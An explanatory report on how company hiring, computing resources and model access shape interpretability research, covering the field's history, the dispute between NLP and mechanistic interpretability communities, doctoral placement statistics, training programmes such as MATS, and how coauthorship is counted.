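# How industry hiring and compute access shape the interpretability research agenda

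## What is interpretability research, and how did companies come to lead parts of it?

Interpretability is research into how AI models produce their outputs. The field exists because developers train modern models rather than writing their behaviour by hand. They choose a design and a training procedure, run the procedure on a very large amount of data, and get a working system without knowing how it works. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

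University language researchers began publishing focused studies of neural networks in about 2016. Since then, much of the best-known work has come from companies that build the models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ many of the researchers and decide who may look inside their strongest systems. The history of this shift is partly about techniques and partly about two groups of researchers who studied much the same thing but for some years rarely read each other's work.

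### Looking inside a language model

A language model predicts how a passage continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have seen a similar sentence in training and stored the answer. The output would be the same either way, so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computations to find out how it produced the answer.

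A model's internals consist of two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights, which the model learns in training, determine how it behaves and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input, such as the sentence about Dallas. These numbers are hard to interpret because many of the network's units, called neurons, stand for more than one thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, researchers have to untangle 25 possible connections between meanings from a single connection in the network.

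Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons (formally, directions in the space of activations) that correspond to one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features that people may be able to understand. It approximates each list of activations x by a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where every d is a fixed direction and almost every f is zero for any given input. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network with 30 million features, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate what the model's neurons compute instead of copying their activations. They labelled features by reading the passages of text that activated them.

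Once the features were labelled, the researchers could trace which ones influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to activate features that push the model towards the output "Austin". A connected group of features like this is called a circuit. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the term formally by treating the network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E. A circuit is then a subgraph C = (V′, E′), with V′ ⊆ V and E′ ⊆ E, that carries out one coherent piece of computation.

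The team traced an imitation of the model, which could yield only hypotheses about Claude, so they tested those hypotheses on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it output something other than a capital. Then they switched off the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in it, and the output became "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not respond this way. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route.

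When the method was published, it had given its inventors satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they wrote up are the successes. Anthropic said that understanding the circuits for a single prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt was only tens of words long.

Probes, which are older and need much less compute, are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to test whether the activations carry a given piece of information. To test whether Haiku's activations carry which state a city is in, researchers would record the activations for many city names, train the classifier on some of the cities, and check whether it picks the right state for the rest. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

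*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reviewed two early studies that show how probes can be useful and how they can mislead. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read from a language model's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When the probe was wrong, they adjusted the activations towards the right answer, and the model's predictions improved. Zhang and Bowman found that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately even from an untrained network with random weights. In such cases, the probe itself may have learned the task.

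Each step above requires access to the model's internals, because it reads or overwrites numbers that never appear in a chat window. Someone with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, sees "Austin" and has to guess how the model got there. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its internals showed that one path had approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly.

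Seeing that discrepancy requires white-box access, which is permission to read, and usually to alter, a model's internals. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because its weights are free to download. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model whose weights stay with Anthropic, so nobody outside the company can repeat the Sacramento experiment on it without Anthropic's permission.

### Two communities, one subject

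The older of the two communities is in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces its first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to 2016 and describes how many of the people involved had trouble finding an audience. That changed in October 2018, when Alishahi and Chrupała, of Tilburg University, and Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins, organised a workshop called BlackboxNLP. It drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people at the host conference signed up. Probing was a leading theme. Two submissions already examined the inside of the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The design was then so new that little was known about why it performed so well.

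In 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The official report of ACL (2020) lists it among four new tracks, on the grounds that understanding how the best models behaved had become critical as the field pushed for higher performance. ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) show that the track was small, with 95 submissions, about 3% of the papers that went through review, and 29 acceptances. Its acceptance rate was 30.5%, compared with 25.2% for the whole conference, excluding desk rejections and withdrawals. These figures cover only interpretability work on language models that was submitted to one conference.

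The newer community started in computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's output for an image, and by 2020 a series of critical papers had cast doubt on them. On 10 March that year, Olah and five co-authors, all at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, which proposed the far more laborious approach of trying to understand one well-known image model, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

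Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, a claim they supported with seven arguments. For the last, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the learned one, and it behaved much like the original.

More articles followed until April 2021 as the "Circuits thread" in Distill, an online journal. The format was deliberately loose, with short pieces on single circuits or small families of features that the journal labelled early-stage exploratory research. OpenAI's staff led the work, but outsiders could join an open Slack channel to propose articles and ask for small projects. Authors already in the thread decided which proposals to include.

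Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in this period, and has said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. The distinction made sense in computer vision but fit less well once the programme turned to language models. Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic, and on 22 December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which opened a series on language models called the Transformer Circuits thread. They compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

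They started with models that had at most two layers and lacked the blocks of neurons found in ordinary Transformers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, had 96 full layers. The simplified models still had attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. In the two-layer models, they found "induction heads", which help a model continue a pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, such a head locates an earlier A, picks up the B that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

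At the time of that first paper, the company's advantage was a team with a shared programme and the time to pursue it. The work did not require privileged access to a large commercial system, and a university group could probably have trained models of the size it used. By the time of the 2025 Dallas study, privileged access had become an advantage too.

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that there had not yet been a comparable project for Transformers or language models. Whether that was fair depends on what counts as comparable. Theirs may well have been the first attempt to recover the complete computation of a language model, however tiny, but other researchers had already spent several years studying what attention heads do. Elhage and colleagues disclaimed novelty for their individual observations, but claims like the one about the missing project would soon annoy people.

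### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their paper because the word "mechanistic" no longer told readers what kind of research it described. They distinguish four senses. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, particularly on language models. Applying these definitions to the three studies already described shows where the definitions differ.

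| Meaning of "mechanistic" | Probes for singular and plural, with activations nudged (2018) | Probes for parts of speech, no intervention (2018) | Dallas and Austin (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds internal causes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broad technical: describes internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the newer community | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

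As the first column shows, Giulianelli and colleagues met the strict technical definition by intervening on a model's activations and measuring the effect, but their work does not qualify in the narrow cultural sense because of who they were. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this third usage describes a paper's authors, not its methods or aims.

Some researchers have tried to restore the term's technical meaning. One proposal would require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the community's own early work, including the work on induction heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the term more loosely, as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can follow. All three definitions involve finding the internal computations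 behind a model's behaviour, which is the most useful plain meaning of the term. The term is also still used as the name of a community, and that use does not always match the technical one.

### The quarrel over rediscovery

Many in the newer community came to language models from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were drawn in by arguments that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs and forums, where few NLP researchers looked. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that when the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that old methods were being presented as new. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, faulted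 one paper for ignoring about five years of directly relevant work.

The clearest case is activation patching, a now-standard tool that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Transformer Circuits paper, credited the technique to a paper published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. They add that several tutorials for newcomers began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a student could enter the field without hearing of the earlier literature. NLP researchers had also been interested in sparse representations of a model's activations since at least 2018.

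The papers' dates, which are easy to check, support the complaint in these examples. It is harder to say how common the problem was, because the evidence of frustration is a handful of posts by individuals, and nobody in this dispute has counted how many mechanistic papers missed an obvious precedent.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's own backgrounds also matter to their account of the field. They classify researchers as mechanistic if they entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the AI safety circles around it, and as NLP if they are closely tied to ACL's interpretability community. By this rule, both belong to the older NLP tradition. Alishahi and colleagues' review of the first BlackboxNLP workshop discusses Saphra's early work, and Wiegreffe co-wrote a 2019 paper in the NLP community's long debate over whether attention explains a model's decisions.

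The newer community saw its contribution differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces, though he acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his account. Nanda, in his 2022 guide, gave no strict definition of the field but wrote that it felt distinct in its culture and its "research taste". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who work at Wrocław University of Science and Technology and apparently belong to neither camp, report that mechanistic researchers argued their detailed explanations gave deeper insight than earlier methods had. They think the clash did some good because it pushed each group to re-examine its methods in light of the other's. However, their history cites Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is not a fully independent account.

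The newcomers' case has some merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves acknowledge that the research on induction heads went beyond earlier work, because it explained how pairs of attention heads act together rather than describing single heads. Researchers use a probe to answer one question about one piece of information, while the Dallas study follows a chain of steps and tests each link. The newer work is much more ambitious, but it is hard to argue that it differs in kind, since an NLP team was already changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals in 2018.

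### Money, attention and a shared label

By 2024 many NLP researchers had begun calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. They also joke about free pizza, a reference to student societies at elite universities where members discuss mechanistic interpretability and existential risk over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability research. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked researchers not yet in doctoral programmes what excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability.

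These facts show that researchers had an incentive to take up the label, but not that it influenced them, since no one surveyed those who did. The same paper also offers a more mundane explanation. Once both groups were studying the same language models with much the same tools, there was little left to distinguish them. The incentive and this convergence probably both played a part.

The grants that Saphra and Wiegreffe list came from philanthropists, not AI companies. They attribute a different kind of influence to Anthropic, whose work often becomes a focus for the rest of the community, as when its results with sparse autoencoders prompted many follow-up papers. Donors who fear AI catastrophe and companies that build AI have backed overlapping research, so it is easy to mistake the donors' influence for the companies'.

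Since then the two communities have drawn closer. BlackboxNLP's 2025 *Call for Papers* listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics. The ninth workshop, in Budapest in 2026, added a challenge to reproduce published findings, and the challenge's reference list (BlackboxNLP, 2026) includes both conference papers and posts from LessWrong, a forum central to the newer community. Influence has also run the other way. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

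Estimates of how large the field has become depend heavily on what is counted. The proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop (2025) record 99 submissions, a third more than in 2018. Introducing the interview with Nanda, Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that such a search misses blog posts and researchers who do this kind of work without using the name. Differences in what is counted affect statistics about interpretability generally, and many of the better statistics avoid this problem only by covering AI research as a whole.

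### Who does the work now

The most visible actors are the frontier companies, which build frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. At Google DeepMind, Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes giving up the ambition of full reverse engineering in favour of safety problems on today's models, where the team can measure whether a method helps. Universities remain the base of the older community. All seven organisers whom BlackboxNLP listed for 2025 held university posts or were doctoral candidates, at the Technion, Boston University, Rice, Tilburg and Groningen.

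Smaller organisations sit between these two, and many of them appear on a single author list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved questions, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, and also from Leap Laboratories, a start-up; EleutherAI, a nonprofit; and MATS, a mentorship programme that places newcomers with established researchers. EleutherAI's interpretability team has trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of an open-weight Llama model and released them for others to use. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning.

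Governments have a smaller presence. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, employs Ayonrinde, whose attempt to define mechanistic interpretability is mentioned above. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is one of the charities that funded the grants Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

Few of these actors could do the work alone, and companies might exert agenda influence through this mutual dependence. Agenda influence is a change in what a field studies that would not have happened without company involvement. It could occur through four channels: people, papers, computing and access to models. Companies hire researchers whom universities and mentorship programmes have trained; a footnote in Sharkey and colleagues' review notes that one contributor did the work before joining Anthropic. People who write a paper together have to agree on a question.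 Somebody has to pay for the hardware that trains an imitation model with 30 million features. Whoever holds the weights of a closed model decides who may look inside it and which of their questions get an answer.

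## Where do the people trained for this work go?

There is more data on hiring than on the other three channels, but nearly all of it covers broader groups: people who earn doctorates in computing or in AI, and people who publish on AI. These groups include interpretability researchers, but none of the main data sets counts them separately. The general figures are still useful as a baseline. If most people with new AI doctorates take company jobs, no special explanation is needed when someone who wrote a thesis on probes does the same.

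### New doctorates in computing

In its annual Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association (CRA) asks North American university departments what their new doctoral graduates in computer science, computer engineering and information went on to do. The survey covers every branch of computing, not only AI and machine learning, which are the most common specialties. Among 2025 graduates of US departments whose type of employment was known, 61.7% went into industry and 32.2% into academia.

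CRA tracks a fixed cohort of 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. In that cohort, industry's share was 63.1% in 2022, 60.0% in 2023, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell to 33.1% in 2025. CRA's summary compares only 2020 (60.4%) with 2025, so it leaves out both the dip in industry's share and the recovery, which reversed most of the decline since 2022. Because the share can move by more than six points in a year, three years of figures are weak evidence of a trend.

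There is also a gap in the data. US departments awarded 2,093 of the doctorates in the 2025 table. CRA knows that 935 of these graduates went to industry, and it does not know what happened to 578. The published 61.7% leaves out the unknowns and divides 935 by the remaining 1,515. If p is the fraction of the 578 who took industry jobs, industry's true share is

(935 + 578p) / 2,093.

The share of graduates who went to industry is 44.7% if none of the missing graduates did and 72.3% if all of them did. The published figure is right only if the missing graduates chose industry at the same rate as the others, and they may not have. Departments may undercount industry because they can find a former student more easily on another university's website than inside a company, but nobody has shown that this happens.

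Neither extreme is likely, and industry's lead over academia is more certain than its exact share. Industry would lose its majority only if fewer than about one in five of the missing graduates had gone there, and academia would draw level only if it had taken nearly nine in ten of them. However, if the 63-department cohort has gaps of similar size, a change in which graduates the departments traced could account for part of the swing between 2024 and 2025.

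### New doctorates in AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers only new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Its numbers come from the Taulbee Survey, so they are a closer look at the same data, not independent confirmation. These are its counts for the last three years, with the government figures and the shares worked out from them.

| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
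|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Total of the three | 362 | 388 | 442 |
| Industry's share of that total | 77.3% | 71.6% | 65.2% |

The list of highlights at the front of the chapter is wrong that the share of new AI PhDs going to industry "has stayed flat." The same list reports that the number of new PhDs rose 22% and that academia took all the growth, which would mean industry's share fell. The number going to industry stayed nearly flat, rising by eight to 288. Industry would have needed about 342 of the 2024 graduates to keep its 2022 share. The chapter's main text correctly reports that the share fell from 77% to 65%. Academia took most of the growth, but not all of it, gaining 66 of the 80 additional graduates, while government gained six.

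Stanford HAI also gives industry's 2024 share as 62.75% and academia's as 31.59%. These are lower than the shares in the table because the total includes roughly 17 people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other position. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes AI Index figures in which industry's 2022 share of this larger total was 70.7%. Industry's share fell on either base.

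Stanford HAI goes a little far in concluding that the shift challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities. The series ends in 2024, when industry's share of all computing doctorates hit its low point before recovering, and AI graduates may or may not have followed the same path in 2025. The chart also has a single category for academia, which does not distinguish a permanent post from a temporary research job that someone might leave for a company a year later. And the companies' steady intake of about 280 people a year may reflect how many beginners they wanted rather than what graduates preferred.

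The shift toward industry is clearer in the longer series. In 2011, 64 new AI PhDs went to industry and 63 to academia. By 2024, even after the recent fall, twice as many went to industry as to academia. However, the whole AI group has only 442 people, and the interpretability graduates among them would be so few that one company's hiring round could change their percentages.

### Following researchers after the first job

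Surveys of new graduates record only the first job, but *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. It matched authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, to US Census Bureau payroll records by name, place and employer. The payroll records show where people went and what they earned after they stopped publishing, which publication data alone cannot show.

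The definitions are broad. An AI researcher is someone who publishes most often in one of seven fields, including machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing and mathematical optimisation. Interpretability is not one of the seven, though most of its researchers would presumably fall under machine learning or natural language processing. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, so it includes hospitals and would include a nonprofit such as EleutherAI.

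By these definitions, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less over roughly the same period, from 27% to 32%. Industry therefore looks far more dominant by number of researchers than by number of papers. Both measures cover AI in general.

The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Most of those who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of older researchers. Some of these departures are graduations, because the study counts people as researchers from their first paper onwards. A doctoral student with a paper and a university salary therefore counts as leaving academia when she takes a company job.

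After 2017, young researchers' moves to firms that were more than 20 years old and had over 1,000 employees increased, while their moves to younger or smaller firms stayed level. That pattern may not hold for interpretability, because Anthropic would have counted as a younger firm and the data end in 2021, the year it was founded.

The pay gap between industry and academia grew most among the highest-paid researchers. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of industry researchers rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they exclude unexercised stock options. The gap in average pay was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

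Pay at the top of the market has since risen further. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. A single reported offer in another specialty doesn't show what interpretability researchers earn, but it gives an idea of what universities are competing with.

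### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also measured how researchers' output changed after a move. They compared academics who went to industry with academics who moved to another university. Both groups had changed jobs, so they were more alike than leavers and stayers would be. The team compared people of the same age, in the same field and year, using moves made between 2004 and 2018. It included only lasting moves, with four years in academia before and four years outside it afterwards.

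Three years after moving to industry, the researchers were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than those who stayed in academia, relative to where each group had started. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had dropped by 30 percentage points, from a starting level of 65%. Their earnings were 63% higher than those of the people who stayed, also relative to where each group had started.

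The estimate for papers is fairly precise. The model's coefficient of −1.04 corresponds to a fall of about 65% (e^(−1.04) − 1 ≈ −0.65), and its standard error of 0.10 gives a 95% range of 57% to 71%. Patents rose by 530%, but these researchers had averaged only 0.06 patents a year before the move, so the increase brings them to less than half a patent a year. The patent estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from about double the original rate to about 18 times it.

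It is harder to say how much of the fall in papers the move itself caused. Two years before moving, the people who later went to industry were writing 2.1 papers a year, compared with 3.4 for those who later changed universities. The industry group was also earning over a third less. Many were probably more junior, and some may already have cared less about publishing. The team found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before they moved, which is reassuring. But researchers who are tired of writing papers have one more reason to choose a company, and comparing people who chose different jobs cannot fully separate that from the effect of the move.

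It is unclear how well the result carries over to interpretability. The moves took place in 2004–2018, mostly before companies had interpretability teams, and the average covers all employers outside universities. Companies also publish some interpretability research on their own websites. A researcher who gave up conference papers to write for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread might look less productive in these data without having published less, if the database did not include the thread. The study did not test whether people changed topic when they changed employer, which matters more for industry's influence on the research agenda than how many papers they wrote.

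### Professors who leave, and professors on leave

Professors make up a small share of these moves, but when one leaves, the university also loses a supervisor. In the best historical count, cited in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded start-ups.

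In 2026 The Atlantic made a rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. This figure and Gofman and Jin's 211 can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because The Atlantic counted the professors present at the companies, whenever they had arrived, while Gofman and Jin counted departures over 15 years. The newer recruits also come from a wider range of subjects, including physics, mathematics and biology. *AI poaching*, a July 2026 Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review, reported that since May Google and Anthropic had hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. Statistics on computing doctorates would miss recruits from all these fields.

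*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a report by 张 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names some of the professors who moved to AI companies in 2026, citing a list compiled by The Information. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic that month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. The article does not identify any of the four as an interpretability researcher.

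Professors on leave are hard to classify in a count of departures because they may come back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a healthy cycle in which academics spend time in industry and bring what they learn back to their students. He doubts that this cycle will survive and expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He says that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. Akcigit and colleagues offer some support from an earlier period, when about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years, though a sizeable minority were not.

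Other academics try to combine university and company jobs. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many of the top company labs let established professors keep their university posts at least part-time so they could keep teaching and supervising. Fortune (2025) found professors divided over whether such arrangements had since become rarer. The payroll data stop too early to settle this. They show that the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share was probably higher, because the data don't include consulting fees.

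Gonzalez cites equipment, and others who left have given similar reasons. Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind because she needed the data, computing and budget that safety research on frontier models requires, according to 爱范儿. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas chose to stay in academia, but they observe in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) that company researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. That early access may matter more to someone who studies a model's internals than to an economist, and a higher university salary would not provide it.

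### What there is on interpretability itself

None of the Taulbee Survey, the AI Index and the Census-linked study reports, for any year, how many people finished an interpretability doctorate and how many of them went to a company. A count of the field's researchers by employer would be almost as useful as those figures, but Rob Wiblin's estimate of "hundreds" of mechanistic interpretability researchers does not break down where they work.

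Individual careers suggest that a data series on doctoral graduates would miss a good deal. Several members of the Circuits team went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits paper, now leads a team at Google DeepMind. These moves shaped the field, but university placement figures don't cover moves between companies.

Figures from mentorship programmes come closer to describing the people trained for this work. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. It pays each fellow a $15,000 stipend and provides $12,000 for computing. In its advertisement for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures include people trained in AI governance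 and security, and MATS was using them to attract applicants.

Many of these fellows would not appear in statistics on new PhDs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 40% of the alumni it analysed from the programme's earlier cohorts held bachelor's degrees when they took part, 40% held master's degrees and 20% held doctorates. Some will have earned doctorates since. But if interpretability recruits heavily through programmes like this one, the share of AI PhDs who go to industry describes only part of the field's intake, perhaps the smaller part.

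The headline figure of 80% makes the fellows' later careers seem better documented than they are. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, about a quarter of the number of fellows it advertises. According to an analysis of the survey, engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented in the sample. This is a more severe form of the Taulbee problem, because most of the outcomes are missing and there is good reason to think that the missing alumni differ from those who replied.

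Earlier surveys found many alumni doing independent research, which fits neither "industry" nor "academia". According to Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*, 49% of the alumni in one survey were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS also followed up 36 scholars who had stayed on for an extension phase in spring 2024. It found that within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 33% were pursuing independent research.

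A few alumni moved into the companies' commercial work. In its 2024 analysis, MATS listed three who were working or interning on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team. Others founded organisations. According to MATS, a scholar from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Alumni also helped start Leap Labs, one of the small companies that contributed to the 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability.

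The Anthropic Fellows programme leads more directly to a company job. It pays engineers and researchers to work on safety questions that Anthropic considers a priority, with the company's staff as mentors. Anthropic says in a job advertisement that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, including one on open-source tools for tracing circuits, and that over 40% joined the company full-time. Mechanistic interpretability was one of several areas on offer for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. The advertisement does not state the size of the first cohort or how many interpretability fellows Anthropic hired.

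A hiring rate of 40% is high for a training scheme. The fellowship may persuade people to join Anthropic who otherwise wouldn't have. It may also work as a long job interview, which attracts people who already wanted to work there and lets the company choose among them. Both probably happen, and to separate them, someone would have to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how many joined a frontier company anyway.

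These programmes also give companies influence before they hire anyone. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from the UK AI Security Institute, independent research groups and Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Fellows join a research stream, and until the summer of 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. A mentor employed by a company could therefore influence which question a stream studied and which fellow worked on it, even if that fellow never joined the company.

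## How often do companies and universities write papers together?

When a company mentor and a university student finish a project, both usually appear as authors on the paper, which leaves a public record of their collaboration. Several recent studies have counted such papers across AI or NLP. They all start from the affiliations authors list, which are harder to interpret than they look.

### Counting the authors of one paper

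The simplest measure counts a paper as joint if at least one author works for a company and at least one for a university. A paper with one company author among thirty therefore counts the same as a paper with fifteen. Fractional authorship instead credits each institution with its share of the authors. On a paper with n authors, each author counts for 1/n, and an author with two employers adds 1/(2n) to each employer's share.

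The review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, who divide as follows.

| Type of employer | Authors | Number | Share of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Anthropic 3, Google DeepMind 2 | 5 | 17% |
| Start-ups | Goodfire 1, Leap Laboratories 1 | 2 | 7% |
| Universities | MIT 3, Northeastern 2, Harvard 1, Tel Aviv 1, Melbourne 1, and 1 shared by King's College London and Imperial | 9 | 31% |
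| Nonprofits and other research groups | Apollo Research 6, seven others with 1 each | 13 | 45% |

Industry's share of this paper's authors is 24% if the 13 authors in the last row count as non-industry. It would be 69% under the rule Akcigit and colleagues used in their payroll study, which counted every employer outside higher education as industry. Most studies of coauthorship use only two categories, so they have to put groups like Apollo Research, an independent AI safety organisation, in one or the other.

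Job changes also complicate the count. One of the three Anthropic authors, Jeff Wu, did the work before he joined. Removing his share would cut Anthropic's from 10% to 7%, but the footnote about him doesn't name his earlier employer, so his share can't be reassigned. Internships raise a similar problem, because a doctoral student who spends a summer at a company can list the company, the university or both on the resulting paper, and that choice can decide whether the paper counts as joint.

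Double affiliations are easy to find in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability with 27 authors, lists Belinda Li under both MIT and Anthropic, and Fazl Barez under both Oxford and Martian, a start-up. If each of them counts as half an author for each affiliation, companies account for 26% of the survey's authorship, about the same as for the review. But Anthropic is the only frontier company listed, and its half an author is 2% of the total, compared with 17% for frontier companies on the review. The simplest measure would count both papers as joint and would not show this difference.

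Fractional authorship also assumes that all authors contributed equally. Apollo Research compiled the 2025 review from the views of the review's contributors, on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Apollo gets 21% of the credit for its six authors, and Schmidt Sciences gets none, though it may have had more say than anyone over whether the review existed.

### Missing and mistaken employers

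Researchers can't read 100,000 author lists by hand, so large studies depend on databases or software. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) explain that databases are a poor guide to AI research because they mainly hold journal articles, whereas AI researchers publish their newest results at conferences. Many database records also omit affiliations. For example, an online catalogue entry for the published version of Sharkey and colleagues' paper lists all 29 names but no employers.

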